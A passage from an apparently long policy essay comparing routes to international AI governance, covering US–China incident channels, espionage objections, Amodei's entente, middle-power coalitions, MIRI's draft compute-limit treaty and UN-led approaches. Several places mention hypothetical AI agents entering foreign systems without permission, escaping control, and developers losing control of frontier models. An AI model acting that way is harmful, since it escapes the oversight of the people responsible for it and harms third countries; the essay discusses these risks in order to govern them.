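4. Finland asks Washington to use the US–China channel. No published rule obliges Washington to pass the message on, or Beijing to answer. It is also unclear whether the channel covers an incident whose victim is in a third country. If Beijing uses the channel first, Washington has no known duty to tell Helsinki.

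5. WAICO offers no firm route, since it does not yet legally exist and its members have no duty to report incidents. Kazakhstan, with its ties to both camps, could carry a message, but only as a favour.

6. Finland's cyber agency writes directly to CNCERT, China's national team for computer emergencies. This is probably the quickest route, but CNCERT need not reply. If the agent used an unknown software flaw, Chinese rules from 2021 may also stop the company from describing it to foreigners other than the product's maker.

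All the binding duties in this case come from EU law. Only one of them could lead the Chinese company to warn Europe, and it applies only if the company has released its model in Europe. Every other exchange between the two sides depends on goodwill, and the company might know the cause for days before anyone in Finland did.

### The objection from espionage

Some American officials would distrust even a simple alert system. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The accusation appeared to rest on companies' suspicions that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from the companies' models. Huxiu reports that three American agencies made similar accusations against six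 Chinese companies in September. The officials' objection would be that if Chinese developers already copy American models, safety cooperation will give them another way to get access to those models.

Safety work can also improve a model's abilities. Developers train models on human feedback to make them behave better, and the same training makes them more useful. A reader could learn a new method of attack even from an incident report.

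Limiting what alerts contain would address much of this concern. A first warning needs only the time, the affected system and the addresses of the attacking servers, and technical details can wait until engineers have repaired the flaw. Distillation through fake accounts doesn't depend on safety cooperation, so refusing to set up a warning system would not prevent it. The Open Skies Treaty is a useful model from arms control. It let states photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with sensors that all parties had approved, and it limited how much detail they could record.

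The reply is weaker for inspections, since an inspector who counts chips may also learn how a company protects them. It is weaker still for elicitation methods and hardware designs, which governments have good reason to withhold. Joint work on verification also risks sabotage, because one side could hide a flaw in the shared tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing those tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. That would make sabotage harder, though a government would still want its own experts to check the tools.

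### The smallest useful set of links

Governments could begin with letters between agencies, which need no treaty and usually no vote in parliament. The most useful addition would be a one-page incident form with four events that require a warning within 24 hours:

- An AI agent enters a computer system in another country without permission.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model.
- Someone steals the weights of an unreleased frontier model.
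- An AI error leads armed forces to act against another state.

Each government would name an office that answers at any hour, probably its national cyber agency, and would send regular test messages. Each would also promise to forward any warning it received to the country affected. The promise would not be legally binding, but in the Finnish case it would commit Washington to passing on what Beijing had told it.

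The other link would be a joint test of published models. An allied institute and a Chinese one could each download the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and run the same harmless prompts. Neither would need access to the other's laboratories. American export rules generally do not cover published information, so the test should raise few licensing problems. The results would show whether the two institutes can reproduce each other's work, which they would need to know before relying on each other's tests.

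Some Chinese experts favour practical steps of this kind. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should cooperate while they compete. But both governments would have to send the right people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds. The United States could give that work to CAISI, while China would have to choose among several research institutes and regulators.

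## Three routes to a global regime and the arguments over them

An incident form and a joint test would connect the allied and Chinese systems, but neither would stop a developer from training a dangerous model. Most people who want binding limits on frontier AI agree that the United States and China must both accept them eventually, but they disagree about who should negotiate first. Some would start with the allied states, some with the United States and China alone, and some with the UN.

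### Allies first, then China

The best-known plan for starting with allies comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called it an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, builds powerful AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
2. The coalition uses its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls "the stick".
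3. It offers the benefits of AI, "the carrot", to countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy.
4. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries find themselves isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, the plan would also use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them. China's leaders would therefore be accepting benefits from a coalition that hoped to change their political system.

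Two other proposals depend less on military superiority. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and acting together so that outsiders could not undermine either effort. Their control of the chip supply chain would give them leverage. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

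Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a new international organisation certify governments, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well states oversee their airlines. A government would earn a certificate by showing that its laws and regulators met common standards for civilian AI. Certified states would not import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions or sell specialised chips to them. China could qualify without changing its political system, which makes this the allied plan closest to Beijing's stated terms. But customs officers could not easily tell which goods involved AI, and models can be downloaded without going through customs.

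Amodei has since moved further from a bargain with China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, he calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement on them. He would instead deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. Democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards restrained the race among their own companies.

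He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. But the essay does not describe a stage at which China helps write the rules. It even suggests that powerful AI may make autocracy an unacceptable form of government. His plan is mainly to manage the danger without China's consent, and it would need another step to lead to a shared regime.

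### What the lead is worth

Amodei's plan works only if the coalition's lead is long enough to allow extra time for safety. He put China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, but the gap between released models was only about three months by Raschka's measure in December 2026, even though Washington has restricted advanced chip sales since 2022. A coalition with a lead of months could lose it before finishing an extra year of safety work.

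Supporters can reply that Washington has never applied the policy fully, because it agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200. They can also argue that computing power will matter more once AI systems do most AI research, because each generation would help build the next. The United States has received about seven times as much of the world's recent AI computing capacity as China, so its lead might then widen quickly. The present gap between models cannot confirm or refute this forecast. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from stricter controls.

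Some critics object to the goal itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argues that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than humans, so the country that builds one first would lose along with everyone else. Amodei agrees that AI could escape control, but denies that theory alone shows this is inevitable or even probable. If Tegmark is right about the danger, a longer lead helps only if democracies use it to stop building, but Amodei expects them to continue at a slightly more careful pace.

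### Pressure and self-reliance

Another objection is that chip controls destroy their own leverage by encouraging China to make its own chips. China's push to do so predates the controls, though American pressure has probably strengthened it. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year.

Nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without the controls. The dispute is partly about timing, because controls can delay China for several years and still leave it more independent afterwards. A coalition that expects to negotiate during the delay can treat the controls as leverage, but if it never makes an offer, it gets only the delay.

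China might also reject rules that others had written, even sensible ones. Supporters can point out that it accepted such rules when it joined the World Trade Organization, but China is much harder to pressure now. A better reply is that the founders could leave some decisions open. For example, they might agree among themselves on how to test models, and promise China an equal part in setting the limits those tests would be used to enforce. That would meet China's objection only if the founders were willing to change their own plans.

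### Do allied blocs help or hinder?

Allied groups can develop tests and rules that a wider agreement would need. The evaluation network's members are learning to run comparable tests, and a UN treaty has already adopted rules from the Budapest Convention, which a mostly Western group wrote. A small group can also write the first draft without giving the least willing state a veto over it.

Those who think blocs hinder a wider agreement can cite China's repeated complaints about exclusive groups and its decision to found WAICO. But China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO cannot have been a response to that group. It may have been a response to the earlier chip controls, or China may have wanted its own organisation anyway.

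Allied pressure has not prevented direct talks either. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. But neither government has announced any limit on frontier models in return for looser chip controls or in response to tighter ones. There is little evidence that pressure makes talks impossible, and none so far that it wins concessions on safety.

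A group's purpose probably affects China's willingness to cooperate more than its existence does. China could use a test that Singapore and Britain developed, as it used parts of the Budapest Convention. It has far less reason to trust a security group whose success depends on keeping technology away from China. When the same governments run both testing and security groups, Chinese officials may suspect that the tests serve the security aims, even if the scientists who run the tests don't intend this.

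### Middle powers without Washington

Some governments would rather not wait for the United States. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes mostly Western leaders organising by text message. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked Canada's Mark Carney to join a plan for new AI rules, Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Four days after its launch, the Call for Control had the support of 26 countries, up from 20, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

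These countries have leverage even though they lack frontier developers. Chipmaking depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and the EU offers a large market. China might also find it easier to accept a text that the United States did not write.

A more forceful version of the idea would use this leverage against both superpowers. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, which the EU and India could roughly meet together. Members would jointly penalize dangerous research, starting with export controls and escalating to complete economic isolation. Acting together would make it harder for the target to single out one country for retaliation. As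 the group grew, each superpower would have a reason to join before its rival did, to avoid being the last one outside.

That last step is the least convincing. The United States could press members one at a time, using trade or military protection as leverage. It suspended its technology deal with Britain over trade disputes that had little to do with AI. Timing is also a problem, because a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept severe economic losses for what it saw as a chance of total victory.

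The research organisation Forethought suggests almost the opposite strategy. Its newsletter argues that American companies will probably be the ones to build superintelligence, leaving middle powers far behind economically and militarily. It says countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should therefore help the United States and take advantage of its need for their support against China. This might protect their interests, but it would make Beijing less likely to trust them to write a neutral agreement.

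### Washington and Beijing first

The argument for starting with the United States and China is that the leading AI developers are there. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, and the two governments would use that time and their combined influence to bring in everyone else.

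The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |

For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ operations. These limits are severe. The draft would ban any training run that reaches a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek-V3's training used more than three times that amount of computation.

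Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take roughly five years to reach the banned level. A small hidden cluster would therefore do little to help anyone cheat, as long as training methods stayed the same.

But training methods improve. The researchers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year, so after a little over two years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 10²⁵. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and proposes interviews with researchers and auditors inside selected organisations. The researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this kind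 of monitoring conceivable. Governments would find it much harder to stop a few people working privately on a new idea.

### Who would decide

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the draft's Executive Council, though the Council could add others. They would have to agree on every positive decision, and each could veto the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore those suggestions and adopt its own amendments without the other parties' consent.

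States that stayed out could not obtain or operate large quantities of AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on their AI hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

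In a separate reply to critics, MIRI emphasises the benefits of joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with money and expertise. MIRI also argues that no outsider could build the most advanced AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies all took part. This is more persuasive than the claim that allies can hold back China, because no third country has a comparable chip industry of its own.

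The plan is still open to the serious objection that it excludes everyone else from the main decisions. The researchers compare their Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, but that board has 35 members. India or the EU might accept limits on AI and still refuse to let two rivals decide when those limits changed. Taiwan's position would be especially awkward because it is the main chipmaker and China claims the island. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material.

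Supporters could answer that the same training limits would apply to everyone, including Americans and Chinese. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less equal, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, yet it has 191 parties. This reply addresses the complaint about unequal limits but not the one about unequal votes.

### Distrust between the two founders

Each founder would have to believe that the other was not cheating. The draft relies on inspectors, satellites, whistleblowers and the two countries' own intelligence agencies, and it requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. But the Council can call for one only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters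 of its executive council vote to stop it.

The draft's other checks reduce the damage from such a veto. Inspectors would already be present at declared facilities, and refusing an inspection would itself raise suspicion. But cheating may be harder to spot than some supporters think. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, but leading companies now train general models at the frontier and then sell them to the public, so the dangerous project and the commercial product may be the same model.

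The researchers admit that their plan would give up America's technological lead and risk exposing sensitive information, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that former enemies have formed defensive alliances against urgent shared threats. The comparison helps only if both governments believe in the threat, and in autumn 2026 Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a conspiracy.

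The draft therefore includes a gradual path as one possible scenario. The two governments have taken a few steps that resemble that path's early stages.

| Stage | What the draft envisages | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks | Short understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions, with no known cyber promise |
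| 2 | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs | An incident channel agreed, but no public sign that it works |
| 3 | Negotiations on limits and trials of verification | Not started |
| 4 | The full agreement | Not started |

Two later stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it. The table could make moving from one stage to the next look easier than it is. A government gives up little by warning of an accident, but a ban on training would stop its leading companies from doing their main work. Success at the second stage would build some trust, but it wouldn't show that either side would accept the third.

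### Agreeing before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that both governments have a reason to negotiate early. Neither yet knows which country will build superintelligence first, so each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country had won the race, it would no longer have this reason to share.

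Whether this works depends on how each side rates its chances. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. If both governments think they have a 50% chance of winning, each should accept any guaranteed share above 25%, and a deal is easy to find. But if Washington rates its chances at 90% while Beijing still rates its own at 50%, Washington would want at least 81% and Beijing at least 25%, which adds up to 106%. The talks would fail because of optimism about winning, even though both governments dislike risk.

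Someone would also have to hold the winner to its promise, and a country with overwhelming power could simply break it. The MIRI draft mentions one possible safeguard, a switch inside each large chip cluster that would let the other government permanently shut the cluster down. Neither country is likely to give its main rival that power while AI runs a growing part of its economy and armed forces.

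### The UN first

Supporters of starting at the UN first cite its legitimacy. An AI disaster could harm any country, so every country should have a say in preventing one. Governments may also be more willing to enforce rules they helped write. And because China has repeatedly asked for the UN to have the central role, it could join without appearing to submit to rules written by the allied states.

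The idea of a global agency has gone in and out of favour. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Guterres supported them. By March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Call for Control and Guterres's appeal revived the idea in 2026.

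Universal agreements usually take a long time to reach and require little of each state. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member then and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had not adopted the text even after rejoining in 2023. The recommendation is not binding and sets no limit on AI training. The UN cybercrime convention does impose legal duties, but it took five years to negotiate and is still far from taking effect.

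A majority of states could move faster by adopting a treaty without the states that object. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters argue that a ban gradually makes the weapons less acceptable. An AI treaty on the same model might eventually influence public opinion in the United States and China, but in the meantime it would not bind OpenAI or Z.ai.

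However, the UN does not have to write the first draft. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee that reported to the UN. The two rivals had settled the central bargain before the wider negotiation, but other states still won changes, including stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968. This process is a better precedent for frontier AI than a private deal between two powers or a treaty that the leading powers reject.

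### Many bodies and no single regime

The Carnegie Endowment expects none of these routes to end in one institution. In a 2024 paper, it argues that governments need international bodies for four broad purposes: understanding the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. Each purpose needs a different set of members. Almost every country should take part in sharing the benefits, while some security work may be possible only among a few governments that trust one another. Separate bodies can also start with voluntary norms while governments cannot yet agree on a treaty.

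The paper recognises that overlapping bodies can leave gaps and let governments choose the forum that suits them best. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement among major powers can fragment a field. To limit the damage, it recommends that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals where they can, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley.

Events since 2024 fit this forecast well. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) offers further evidence that governments are learning from one another without a central authority. J.P. Singh's team at George Mason University used software to compare the topics in national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published. Many strategies fell into groups, and some countries linked two groups, as Spain did with the EU and Latin America. But China and the United States, whose policies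 matter most for frontier models, did not group with any other state. The method also measures similarity in language, which may not lead to similar policy.

Coordination without common limits would reduce some grave risks more than others. It could help where governments can act on shared information themselves. For example, a reliable warning could keep Beijing from mistaking an escaped American AI agent for a deliberate attack. Hospitals and power companies could use shared test results to learn which kinds of hacking to prepare for.

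Loss of control is different, because one laboratory could cause a disaster even if every other laboratory behaved well. A better reporting system might reveal the danger earlier, but someone would still need the authority to stop the training run. Someone would also need the authority to stop the release of an open-weight model that could help make a biological weapon, because other governments cannot recall it afterwards. Coordination would reduce these risks substantially only if it led to limits or persuaded each government to impose similar ones at home.

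If Chinese and American officials relied on similar evidence about a dangerous capability, each government might restrict it for its own protection without signing an agreement. But either could lift its restriction at any time, and a government that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to do so.

### Comparing the routes

The entries below apply the four tests to each starting point. They are rough judgements about the position in late 2026.

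| Who starts | Open to China? | China's reason to join | Duties others can check | Frontier developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied states | Late, and mostly on their terms | Chips and markets, while it needs them | Possible among members | American ones, if Washington takes part |
| Middle powers | Yes, if the text is neutral | Access to markets and equipment | Possible for products sold to members | Few, except through trade |
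| United States and China | Yes, from the beginning | American restraint | Possible, but only with intrusive inspections | Nearly all |
| The UN | Yes, from the beginning | An equal voice | Weak so far | All in theory, few if Washington refuses |
| Overlapping bodies | Yes, in some of them | Different in each body | Few at present | Some, mostly through voluntary promises |

Starting with the United States and China would cover the most important developers soonest, but it requires the most trust, and the two governments have little trust in each other. The UN offers China the terms it prefers, but the current American government rejects them. Allied states can begin most easily, but this plan includes the least explanation of why China would later agree.

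These starting points can be combined. Allied institutes could develop tests while the two presidents discussed limits, and the UN could then open the result to other states. The starting points conflict mainly over chips, which Washington could either keep denying to China to preserve its lead or offer in return for verified restraint.

### Facts and values

Better evidence would narrow some of these disagreements. The most important of these is over how long control of chips will give allied states leverage. If China needs ten more years to match their chip output, they have time to agree among themselves first, but if it needs only two, they should make China an offer soon, before they lose most of that leverage. Figures on how many advanced chips Chinese factories produce, and how many leading Chinese models are trained on them, would help settle this, as would several years of data on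 whether the gap between Chinese and allied models widens when controls tighten.

The difficulty of controlling superintelligence and the reliability of inspections are also questions of fact, and experts may not settle either before governments have to choose. But someone who changed their mind about either would often have to change their preferred route too. For example, Amodei's case against an agreement would be much weaker if inspectors could show that China had stopped.

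Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two officials both believe that an AI race carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and that a joint pause would cut this to 2% but add a 20% risk of Chinese domination because China might cheat. The first official considers domination half as bad as extinction, so to them the pause is as bad as a 12% risk of extinction (2 + 20 × 0.5), slightly worse than the race. The second considers domination a tenth as bad, so to them the pause is as bad as a 4% risk of extinction (2 + 20 × 0.1), much better than the race.

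People also disagree about whether democracies have a special right to lead, and better chip statistics would not settle that question. Amodei believes they do, though he wants firm limits on how their governments use AI. The American magazine Current Affairs calls his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to America's use of military force.

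They also wouldn't show how much say other countries should have. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction might accept a council of two countries if it worked. The Kenyan or Brazilian government could share the fear of extinction and still object that two countries had no right to decide for everyone, particularly if the agreement let them bomb a data centre in a state that had never signed it.
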